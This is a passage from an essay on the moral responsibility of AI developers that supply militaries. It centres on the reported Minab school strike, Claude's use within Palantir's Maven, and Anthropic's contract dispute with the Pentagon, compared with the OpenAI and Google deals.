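| CACI (jury verdict of 2024, reversed 2026) | Required | Required: a conspiracy to mistreat prisoners | Mistreatment at one prison | Not a separate requirement |

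## What an AI developer can know and control: the Minab school strike

The men convicted over Zyklon B knew how it was used and had power over its supply. An AI developer that supplies an army may know much less about how officers use its product, yet keep more control over it than a merchant has over a tin of gas he has sold. How much the developer knows and controls depends partly on whether its model is more like a part, which leaves the factory for good, or a service, which the supplier keeps providing.

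Anthropic had to face this question after missiles destroyed a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military was using Anthropic's model Claude in the campaign.

### A part or a service

An AI developer can often change its model after delivery, see how it is used and train it to refuse certain requests, which the fastener manufacturer in the warehouse case cannot do with a bolt. The developer releases new versions of the model and decides which customers get them. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can monitor how customers use it and close an account. Its engineers may also work with a customer to adapt the model to a particular job, which gives them a chance to ask what the job is.

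A developer loses some of its knowledge and control when its model runs on a classified military network, where outsiders cannot readily see what officers type or what the model answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), AI companies have limited visibility into how the military uses their tools in combat. The developer still decides whether to supply the next version and how the model behaves when it leaves the company. Refusal training is valuable because it works even when the company can't see how the model is used.

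A model can refuse only what it can recognise as wrong. Suppose an officer asks it to summarise the files on a naval base, and the files are too old to show that one of the buildings is now a school. The model has no reason to refuse. Refusal training can stop a model from helping to plan a massacre, but it gives little protection against an honest mistake in the data.

### What the AI firms agreed to build

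*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of records that the news website The Intercept obtained by suing the government. The records cover the contracts that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed with the Pentagon in July 2025. The firms agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", and all four contracts provide for a two-way exchange of information.

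Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge who studies AI in war, told Biddle that under these terms engineers work "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. That may be too strong, since many of the documents are heavily redacted and building a prototype falls short of choosing a target. Still, a firm that agrees to build warfighting tools is closer to the fastener manufacturer that designs a new bolt for a missile than to a maker of ordinary bolts.

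The records contain less about Claude's role in the Iran war, and only OpenAI's covers use on classified networks. Claude had also reached the military through the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) dates Claude's merger with Maven to late 2024, months before Anthropic signed its own Pentagon contract. The July 2025 contracts therefore do not show what Anthropic could see or control inside Maven.

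The request for "minimal refusal rates" comes from an updated version of OpenAI's contract. OpenAI told Biddle that the document was an early draft, that the company had rejected the wording and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and a government lawyer at first confirmed that the document was final. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into it.

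What OpenAI signed is therefore in dispute, but the company itself confirms that the Pentagon made the request. A military can have good reasons for the request, since a model that will not discuss explosives is useless to a bomb disposal team. But a developer that agrees to it gives up the main control that still works on a network it cannot see. The developer should instead ask which refusals are getting in the way and remove only those it can justify removing. If OpenAI's account is accurate, a supplier can reject the wording and keep the contract.

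### The strike

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, according to Air Force Times. The building had once been part of the base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence separated the two by 2016. The watchtowers had been removed, and the school had three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found an outdoor play area visible on Google Earth as far back as 2017. The school also had a website, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

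Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian deaths, reconstructed the morning of the strike from the accounts of survivors, relatives and local media. When the war began, the school announced it was closing, and teachers started calling parents. Many parents said the calls came half an hour or less before the strike. A missile hit the school at about 11:20. A Red Crescent doctor said the principal and a teacher then took a group of pupils to the prayer room for protection, and that a second missile hit that area.

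The death tolls vary by source. Within hours of the strike, the governor of Minab announced that 51 pupils had died, and the education ministry raised the figure to 149 the next day, according to Airwars. The New York Times reported that by 11 March Iranian officials put the total at 175 or more. In April the prosecutor of Minab County lowered an earlier official count of 168 to 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, of whom 123 were children aged 13 or under. The Airwars count is more reliable than the prosecutor's because its researchers checked names against sources independent of the Iranian government.

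### How the school became a target

In March, people briefed on the military's preliminary investigation gave The New York Times the first official explanation. They said officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had used Defense Intelligence Agency data that labelled the school building as a military target. Officers are supposed to check such old data against newer satellite images, and investigators did not yet know why nobody had done so.

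Bloomberg published a fuller account in September, based on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to Chennamkulath's summary, *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026), some intelligence analysts had noticed that the site had changed, but the information never reached the main database that officers used for targeting. Bloomberg's sources also blamed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) adds that specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike. Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

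In the warehouse case, one officer left one report unopened. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the whole system failed at Minab, because the government had the right information but no reliable process for getting it to the people who needed it. That would make the strike easier for a supplier familiar with the system to foresee than a single officer's lapse.

Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to withhold the review until after the midterm elections on 3 November. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) says it was still unpublished on 26 November. The government has not formally accepted blame. According to the Associated Press (2026), an official with knowledge of the inquiry said the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the site of the school.

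A United Nations fact-finding mission reached a harsher conclusion than the leaked accounts. Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), a Reuters report, says the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out an indiscriminate attack, which is a war crime. The mission considered the failure to update the database and confirm the target reckless, not merely negligent, because it believed the US struck the building while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". American officials have said that their operations follow the law of armed conflict, and President Trump said in June that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose.

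Trump's remark is compatible with the mission's finding, since recklessness does not require an intention to hit a school. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would require. But if the mission is right, the Minab strike was a grave wrong as well as an accident, and a supplier that knowingly contributed to such recklessness would bear considerable blame.

### Maven's part and Claude's

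Much more is known about Maven's part in the strike than about Claude's. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. Officers can use it to list targets, rank them by importance and match each one with a unit and a weapon. According to Klare, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March that a commander could now identify a target and act on it within one system. Bloomberg's sources said that the school was among the sites Maven recommended for attack on the first day, and that some people at Central Command trusted its recommendations too much.

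This account is second-hand and rests on anonymous sources, but it fits the evidence from March. Officials said then that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. They may have been right about where the error started, since the false label came from a human-maintained database. But Maven could still have made it worse by turning that label into a recommendation that looked as reliable as the others.

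Palantir's responsibility therefore depends partly on whether Maven showed officers how old the information about each site was. In the warehouse case, the contractor's engineer could have added a warning about old surveillance, and a similar warning might have saved the school. Palantir shares some of the blame if it knew the databases were unreliable and built no such warning, but less if it offered one and the military turned it down.

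Accounts of Claude's general role differ. The New York Times wrote that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Klare describes the combined system as generating and ranking target lists. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude in the strikes to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. The Iranian targets may have included the school, but none of these accounts connects Claude to it specifically. Maven also uses other AI tools, so its recommendation of the school may not have come from Claude.

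How much Anthropic contributed depends on the answer. If Claude never processed the school's record, Anthropic contributed to the campaign but hardly to this strike. If Claude processed the false label and repeated it in a summary or ranking, it passed on someone else's mistake, as almost any software that reads a database would have done. Anthropic's position would be worst if Claude also had the newer images or the analysts' notes and did not flag the contradiction. The company would then have to explain how it had tested the model for such work.

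The military might also have struck the school without any AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had supplied wrong targeting data, and military planners assumed that the agency had verified the site. George Tenet, the CIA's director, blamed poor database maintenance by an overstretched workforce. The resemblance to Minab is a reason to doubt that Claude, or even Maven, was essential to the mistake. But this kind of failure was well known, so anyone building targeting software should have expected out-of-date records.

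### What Amodei said he did not know

In a June interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen". He said Anthropic did not have access and that "we don't know exactly how these models were used". But he thought the use had not broken Anthropic's policies, because the company's principle was that a human makes the final decision, and he believed the military had followed it.

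The Next Web objects that someone who does not know how the military used the model cannot know whether it obeyed the principle. This is a little unfair to Amodei, who could know that an officer approves every strike without knowing what Claude did before the approval. David Petraeus, a retired general, also said in October that he believed a person had made the decision at Minab. But such general knowledge shows only that somebody approved the strike, not that the officer had the time or information to make a real decision, and Anthropic could not check.

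Amodei's ignorance was real, and for a single strike it is a good excuse. No company could expect Central Command to send it the target list on the first night of a war. But on Lepora and Goodin's account, suppliers are also responsible for what they could and should have found out. Before the war, Anthropic knew that its model ran inside a targeting platform and that armies make targeting mistakes. It could have asked what Claude did with old or conflicting records, and whether officers saw the sources behind each recommendation. The customer could have answered these questions without revealing any targets, because they concern how the system works.

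A developer that agrees to supply a classified network accepts that it will be unable to see most of what happens there. The secrecy may be justified, but the developer chose to work under it, just as a firm chooses to sign a ten-year contract with no right to withdraw, so it cannot treat the resulting ignorance as bad luck. The choice may still be defensible, because a developer that insisted on watching every use would probably lose the work to a rival, and an army has good reason not to let a private company read its plans. But these are reasons for accepting the risk of contributing to something like Minab, and the developer has to be able to defend them afterwards.

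A developer could ask for several terms that fall between full access and none. Staff with security clearances could test the model on the network using realistic records, some of them deliberately out of date. The customer could agree to report serious incidents in which the model played a part, even if only in a short summary. The developer could also make supplying its next version conditional on learning what had gone wrong with the last one. A firm that asks for such terms and fails to get them has a much better excuse for its ignorance than one that never asks.

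By the time of the strikes, Anthropic could also do little about how officers used Claude. Hours before, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using it because of the dispute over Anthropic's red lines, but Olson writes that removing it would take months. Anthropic's most important decisions came earlier, when it allowed Claude into Maven and when it agreed to the terms.

A disaster also changes what a developer knows. In March, newspapers reported that officers had relied on unverified data, and after that every firm supplying the campaign had a reason to ask its customer what had changed. Like the cloud host in the warehouse case, a firm that keeps supplying its customer after such a report without asking has a weaker excuse for the next mistake than for the first.

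### A human makes the final decision

The principle that Amodei cited rules out weapons that choose and attack their own targets, but it does not ensure that the human decision is a good one. Central Command struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. In the first 38 days, according to a White House count that Klare cites, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets, or about one every four minutes. Bloomberg reported that Maven had cut the time needed to prepare proposed target lists from hours to minutes.

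These averages do not show how long anyone looked at a particular target, because many officers work at the same time and can prepare targets in advance. Just over 80 people working twelve-hour shifts could have given each of the first day's 1,000 targets an hour of one person's attention. The New York Times reports that two intelligence agencies have dozens, even hundreds, of analysts at the military's commands to help develop targets. The school was a fixed building, and the United States and Israel chose the day the war began, so the pace of the attack did not prevent anyone from checking the site the week before.

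The decision to put too little staff time into checking targets therefore explains more about Minab than speed does. But software that produces targets much faster than people can check them makes that decision easier. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that officers have an "exceedingly small" window to review targets, and that mistakes will follow. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, has warned that human approval could become little more than a "rubber stamp". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, has questioned whether a thousand targets would be "the right targets".

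The quality of review matters more as the number of targets grows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one record in a thousand has an error that would lead to an attack on civilians. A list of 13,000 targets would then contain 13 such records. Reviewers who catch nine out of ten would miss one or two, while hurried reviewers who catch only half would miss six or seven. A human makes every final decision in both cases, but the hurried review would lead to about five more attacks on places such as schools or clinics.

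People also tend to trust a machine's recommendation because a machine made it, which researchers call automation bias. An officer who sees a ranked list of sites, all in the same format, has no particular reason to doubt the one that is wrong. As in the warehouse case, a supplier whose product helped to mislead the officer cannot defend itself by pointing to the officer's free choice.

Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, thinks people worry too much about whether a human or a machine decides. In his experience, civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and he told O'Connor that AI can speed up such errors. He thinks the biggest risk depends on whether anyone checks the results afterwards. If he is right, the Pentagon's delay in publishing its review matters to suppliers as well as the public, because a developer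 cannot correct a fault that the customer keeps secret.

The political theorist Elke Schwarz takes the criticism further in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Schwarz, 2026). She argues that debates about "responsible AI" mostly concern whether a system complies with the law, and that this risks hollowing out ethical thinking about war. The word "responsibility" comes from Latin terms for pledging something in return, and she takes it to mean answering to the people an action affects, as human beings and not as data points. Instead of asking how to make weapons comply with the law, she would ask whether present actions are likely to lead to a more violent future.

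Her argument applies well to the "human decides" reply. Engineers can build a rule that an officer must approve each strike into software as a button, and the officer can press it without thinking about who is in the building. But Minab is an awkward example of her claim that lawful conduct can still be unethical, since the law already required officers to verify their targets, and stricter compliance would probably have saved the school. Sarah Yager, Human Rights Watch's Washington director, said in the organization's *Iran* (2026) that the reported findings showed a violation of the laws of war that could not be "boiled down to a blameless mistake".

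Schwarz's broader question is more useful to a supplier deciding whether to help at all. Even if every target in a campaign is lawful, faster targeting might make it easier to start wars or harder to end them. According to sources cited by Axios, Central Command had told the White House by July that its list of Iranian targets was mostly exhausted, but the war continued. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused the number of strikes with progress towards victory. A company that sells faster targeting has some reason to ask what purpose the speed will serve, although the company is poorly placed to predict the course of a war.

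### Foreseeable uses and three duties

Two years before the Minab strike, *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (Trusilo and Danks, 2024) proposed an early framework for makers of dual-use AI. Like the "picking your battles" argument, it holds developers responsible for uses they could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not they intended them. Trusilo and Danks add that refusing to think about the consequences doesn't excuse a developer, just as it doesn't excuse someone who throws a rock at another person's head.

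Trusilo and Danks consider military use of civilian AI clearly foreseeable, because a general model can help with almost any task. Palantir had already demonstrated a battlefield assistant built on a freely available language model from EleutherAI, a research group that had not designed it for war. Trusilo and Danks conclude that developers bear some responsibility for such uses by default, but can reduce or even remove it by taking precautions, and they propose three.

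- **Capability testing.** Developers should compare how well experts and novices perform conflict-related tasks with the system, for example experienced commanders and college students, to find out how much it adds to what people could already do.
- **Watermarking.** Developers should hide identifying marks in the model itself and in its outputs, so that investigators can trace a misused system back to its maker.
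- **Monitoring and reporting.** Developers should watch for conflict-related uses and share what they find through a clearinghouse led by government.

The idea of foreseeability applies readily to Claude, but the precautions suit a different problem. Trusilo and Danks were mainly concerned with people who misuse civilian systems, and they excluded systems designed for security purposes, such as Maven. Claude's use in Maven was known without a watermark. Testing whether a model makes novices more dangerous would not have shown how experienced officers treat its output when they are in a hurry. The equivalent test for a military supplier would hide a few outdated records in a long list of targets and measure how many of them officers catch with and without the software.

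Monitoring is the duty most relevant to Minab and the one where practice has fallen furthest short. Trusilo and Danks thought developers could not object on privacy grounds, since most already make money from users' data. They said less about military secrecy, which is a much stronger objection. Their clearinghouse also depends on a government willing to report problems, but at Minab the government was the user, and nine months later it had still not published what went wrong. Amodei said Anthropic had no access, so it was not monitoring in the case where monitoring mattered most.

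According to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and now makes more use of AI to verify intelligence. This is sensible, because software that compared each target with recent images and public websites might well have flagged a school with a painted sports field and its own web page. Lewis says that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so do not get them. A developer can offer such features without being asked, and can refuse to supply the rest of a system without them.

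## Supplying with limits: the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Before the Minab strike, Anthropic had prohibited the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Neither limit concerned how officers check their targets. The company accepted a wide range of other military work, and the Pentagon blacklisted it for insisting on the two limits. Unlike Dow, which could only choose whether to make napalm, a software firm can supply an army and still forbid particular uses. The dispute therefore raises the question of how refusing some uses affects a supplier's responsibility for the rest.

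### From "any lawful use" to a blacklist

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion in which the federal appeals court in Washington set out how the dispute began. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept contractual bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the change. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

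In the statement announcing the refusal, Amodei wrote that "Anthropic understands that the Department of War, not private companies, makes military decisions," using the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He added that the company had never objected to any particular operation, and that the armed forces already used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. He accepted that the department could choose another contractor and offered to help with the handover.

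He gave a different kind of reason for each limit. He called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life. He thought fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's models were not reliable enough to run them, and he had offered to work with the department on improving them. Better models could therefore remove his objection to autonomous weapons, but not his objection to surveillance.

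On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days. Emil Michael, an under secretary, gave the reasons in a memo. He wrote that Anthropic would not allow all lawful uses of Claude, that it could change the model's guardrails, and that one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports said the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the raid that captured Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working. Anthropic suggested that the episode reflected a misunderstanding, and said it had no remote "kill switch".

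Hegseth had applied the label under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation on 26 March. She found that the department was punishing the company for criticising it in the press, which she called "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. In August she struck that designation down. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with it, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports.

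The Washington court handles challenges under the other law, a 2018 act on the security of government purchasing. In April it refused to pause the label, and on 25 September it upheld the label by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but he held that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever their motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the department cannot keep using old versions forever. He also found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation.

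Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress was targeting deceptive acts such as sabotage, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

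### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the day after Anthropic's refusal, and published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The department may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI says it has the same two red lines as Anthropic and a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring.

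The contract, however, bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it adds little to existing rules. An amendment of 2 March goes further on surveillance. It bans deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data the government buys, which was the gap Amodei had pointed out. Sceptics still think the wording is vague enough to allow some domestic surveillance, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*. For instance, the ban covers only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, so much depends on how the department describes what it is doing.

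OpenAI relies more on engineering than on these clauses. It runs the models only on cloud servers, keeps "full discretion" over their safeguards and involves its own security-cleared staff. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. That is fair for a drone that has lost its radio link, but a weapon that stays connected could take its targets from a server. The contract also holds the department to the surveillance and weapons rules in force at signing, even if the law later loosens them.

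Google followed in April, allowing "any lawful government purpose" on classified networks. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* reports that, under the contract, the model "should not" serve for mass surveillance at home, or for autonomous weapons unless humans have "appropriate" oversight of them. The article interprets this as advice rather than a prohibition, and the clause doesn't define "appropriate". Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, complained publicly that the company "can't veto usage".

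Yet in February Google had withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice control for drone swarms. It officially cited a lack of resources, but records reviewed by Bloomberg show that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review. Google therefore seems to distinguish between selling access to a general model and building a particular weapon. The Next Web doubts that this distinction means much on a classified network, where the customer can use the general model for the same purpose. The distinction still matters, because engineers who build swarm controls know exactly what the controls are for, but it gives Google no control over what the customer builds.

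| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | National security uses, with two exceptions | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Mass domestic surveillance | Ban | Ban on deliberate surveillance, including with bought data | Advice against it |
| Fully autonomous weapons | Ban | Ban where law or policy already requires human control | Advice against them without "appropriate" oversight |
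| Control of safeguards | Anthropic trains each version but cannot see classified use | OpenAI, through its own servers and staff | Google, which adjusts them at the government's request |

Anthropic had the firmest wording, but OpenAI may be better able to check whether the Pentagon keeps to the terms. If OpenAI's staff can see how officers use the model, the company will also find it harder to claim ignorance when something goes wrong.

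### Keeping a product out of the worst uses

The reading most favourable to Anthropic is that limits reduce a supplier's responsibility by preventing the worst uses. On Lepora and Goodin's account, a supplier has more to answer for the more wrongs it contributes to. Suppose an army wants a model for three wrongful purposes, and a firm's share of blame, on an invented scale, would be 2 for careless targeting, 3 for spying on citizens and 4 for unreliable autonomous weapons. A firm without limits could have a total of 9, while a firm with Anthropic's limits, which rule out the last two purposes, would have 2 if the limits hold.

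A supplier can also set limits of this kind without knowing the facts of any one raid. A refusal may influence other firms too. OpenAI tightened its surveillance terms four days after Anthropic's refusal, and both OpenAI and Google now say they share Anthropic's red lines. Public criticism of OpenAI's deal may also explain the tighter terms, though the critics were probably comparing the deal with the terms Anthropic had insisted on.

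But the firm's score for careless targeting is 2 with or without the limits. A pub landlord who refuses to serve children deserves credit for that, but is no less to blame for serving a drunk customer who is about to drive home. Anthropic's limits therefore can't reduce its share of responsibility for a use it allowed, such as analysing intelligence for air strikes.

How far the total falls depends on whether the limits stopped anything. The Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026), a commentary from an Indian think tank, calls both Anthropic's red lines and the Pentagon's reaction "somewhat performative" given what the technology might do today, and argues that the real fight was over who sets the terms for the future. Amodei's statement partly supports this. He wrote that, to his knowledge, the two exceptions had not slowed the armed forces' adoption of Claude. If so,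 the limits had probably prevented little by February. The Pentagon still went to great lengths to remove them, which suggests it at least wanted to keep its options open.

### Evidence that the firm could refuse

The opposite reading is that the limits increase Anthropic's responsibility. A firm that accepts whatever the government asks can claim it had no say, but Anthropic publicly refused the Secretary of Defense and is still in business. If it could hold out over surveillance, it could also have insisted on a minimum time to review each target. A company that considers the military uses of its product and forbids two of them also appears to have approved the others. Katsas's opinion lends support to this reading, although he was writing about risks to the military. If Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves in every version, it has a continuing influence that a missile maker gives up on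 delivery.

However, this reading has the awkward consequence of favoring firms that never refuse anything. xAI could also have asked for limits when it agreed to any lawful use. Anthropic's refusal showed that suppliers had this freedom but did not create it, and a firm that never tests the freedom still has it. On Lepora and Goodin's account, a supplier is also responsible for what it should have found out, so xAI does not reduce its responsibility by not examining the uses it permits. Because Anthropic set limits, it cannot claim that it had no choice about targeting, but that was a poor excuse for its competitors as well.

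Refusing two uses also doesn't prove that a firm could bear the losses from refusing a third. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. During the negotiations, one more condition might have ended a deal that would have survived two. But once the Pentagon had decided to exclude any supplier that would not accept all lawful uses, a condition about targeting would have done Anthropic little further harm. Amodei instead offered to keep Claude available on the terms already proposed for as long as the department needed it. He had a good reason, since withdrawing software during operations can endanger the people who rely on it. But Anthropic chose those terms after losing the customer's goodwill, so it must be able to justify them.

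### Saving the fight for what matters most

"Pick your battles" is everyday advice to choose where to resist, because nobody can win every fight. Under the "picking your battles" argument, a supplier is also responsible for what it chose not to resist. On the third reading, Anthropic's limits are simply prudent. A firm has little leverage over an army, so it should use what it has where the stakes are highest.

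Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, defended the company in similar terms in 2024, after it agreed to supply Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies through Palantir. He showed Anthropic his post before publishing it but wrote that the views were his own. He argued that anyone who takes catastrophic risks from AI seriously has to engage with the US government, and that trying to block it from using AI "is not a viable strategy". He thought a few lines needed great care, but that intelligence analysis was fine. He borrowed the journalist Ezra Klein's criticism that liberals load so many good aims onto each project that little gets built, and worried that people in AI safety would make the same mistake by trying to prevent every possible government misuse as well as a catastrophe.

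Some regular critics of Anthropic agreed with Hubinger. One doubted that the main dangers from AI had much to do with military technology. Another replied that a model trained to help kill people might, other things being equal, be more likely to become dangerous itself. Several people thought Hubinger was too trusting. One pointed out that Facebook's rules had not stopped American agencies from running disinformation campaigns on it, and suggested that a few Anthropic employees should check how the agencies used Claude.

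The most useful reply asked what future event would make Hubinger call the partnership a mistake. The commenter imagined a pro-American despot torturing to death tens of thousands of union activists and their relatives after Claude helped identify them. The commenter later regretted the tone of the post, but the question is a fair test of anyone who recommends saving leverage, because that advice makes sense only if something would lead the firm to use it.

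Anthropic did reach such a point in February 2026, but by then it was defending narrower restrictions. In 2024 another Anthropic employee had replied to Hubinger's post with the terms then in force, which allowed selected agencies to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis but kept the company's bans on domestic surveillance and on "the design or use of weapons". By 2026 the bans at issue covered only *mass* domestic surveillance and *fully autonomous* weapons. Another commenter had predicted something like this, writing that usage policies were not commitments and that Anthropic would probably allow weapons work if it became very profitable. The change may owe as much to a different view of what the country needed as to money. Either way, a firm that keeps postponing a confrontation can give up most of what it meant to defend before the confrontation comes.

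The best argument for choosing these two uses is that they threaten the checks that restrain all the others. A supplier that defers to elected leaders relies on voters being able to remove them, and mass surveillance can help a government intimidate its opponents and stay in power. Deferring to commanders is safer when soldiers can refuse a criminal order, but a fully autonomous weapon has no conscience that could lead it to refuse. If Anthropic could win only two concessions, there was a strong case for choosing these.

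However, a firm can walk away even if it has no leverage, meaning no power to change what its customer does. Having little leverage is a good reason not to quarrel over small wrongs, but it does not excuse helping with a grave one. Staying might still be the lesser evil if the firm's influence prevents more harm than its product contributes to. Anthropic's experience is discouraging, because the military depended on Claude and struggled to replace it, yet Anthropic still could not keep two restrictions that, as far as Amodei knew, had not hindered anyone.

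### Selective virtue

Some critics see the choice of red lines as self-serving or arbitrary. Amodei supported lawful foreign intelligence work, and one reader from outside the United States asked whether Anthropic thought mass surveillance of everyone else was fine. One reason to treat domestic surveillance differently is that a government can use what it learns about its own citizens to escape their control. But foreigners also have an interest in privacy, and they cannot vote against the government that is watching them. Mass surveillance of them needs a justification beyond the fact that they are foreign.

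Others thought Anthropic hypocritical for calling on the government to regulate AI and then resisting the government's demands. Wiblin replied that it has always mattered how the government gets involved and on what terms. It is consistent for a company to support safety laws for its whole industry and to object to a contract that would remove its own safeguards.

A firm can accept some military uses and refuse others without hypocrisy, but the charge becomes serious when its reason for refusing one use applies equally to a use it accepts. Anthropic refused to supply autonomous weapons because its models make too many mistakes to be trusted with people's lives without human judgment. Shanahan, the creator of Project Maven, agreed that the red lines were "reasonable". But he also called language models "not ready for prime time in national security settings", according to Fortune, and described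 autonomous weapons as only the clearest case. A model that ranks targets for officers who have no time to check them can influence who dies almost as much as one that fires the missile.

Axios reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has asked Congress for a "five-second rule" on AI weapons, to keep human approval from becoming a formality. Five seconds is a very low standard, because nobody could have discovered in that time that the building in Minab was a school.

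### Limits on uses and limits on outcomes

A supplier that bans certain uses of its technology can still contribute to terrible outcomes. As far as anyone knows, an officer approved the Minab strike, and Amodei thought it had not broken Anthropic's policies. A ban on a use can also prevent a better outcome. Suppose tests showed that a ship's autonomous defences wrongly fired on one aircraft in 10,000, while tired crews did so on one in 2,000. A firm that refused on principle to supply the autonomous system would leave passengers at greater risk.

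Suppliers still have practical reasons to restrict uses rather than outcomes. Both parties can agree at signing on roughly what a ban on autonomous weapons covers, but civilian deaths depend on intelligence, the enemy and luck, and the customer may keep the facts about them secret. A contract that let a software company withdraw whenever it thought too many civilians had died would also bring the company much closer to supervising the war.

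Conditions on how officers use the product would help more. A contract could specify how old the data on a target may be, or what share of planted errors reviewers must catch before the system goes into service. These conditions would make a disaster like Minab less likely and still leave every decision about a strike to the commander. The closest clause in OpenAI's published terms cites a Pentagon directive that requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment, but that directive already applied to the armed forces before OpenAI signed.

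### Whether "lawful" is enough

The Pentagon has serious reasons for demanding that Anthropic permit all lawful uses. Congress and the courts decide what the armed forces may do, and military lawyers apply those rules to particular operations, but no legislature has passed a supplier's extra restrictions. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said permitting all lawful uses would keep Anthropic from "jeopardizing critical military operations". Katsas took seriously the possibility that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. OpenAI said the Pentagon regarded mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans for it.

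The best reply is Amodei's example of the records that the government can buy without a warrant. OpenAI's amendment supports his point, because a ban on tracking Americans with bought data would have been unnecessary if the law had already clearly forbidden it. The legal gap is wider for weapons, since a directive that sets out how to test autonomous systems implies that the armed forces may use some of them. On a classified network, the department itself initially decides what is lawful, and the supplier may never learn how it decided.

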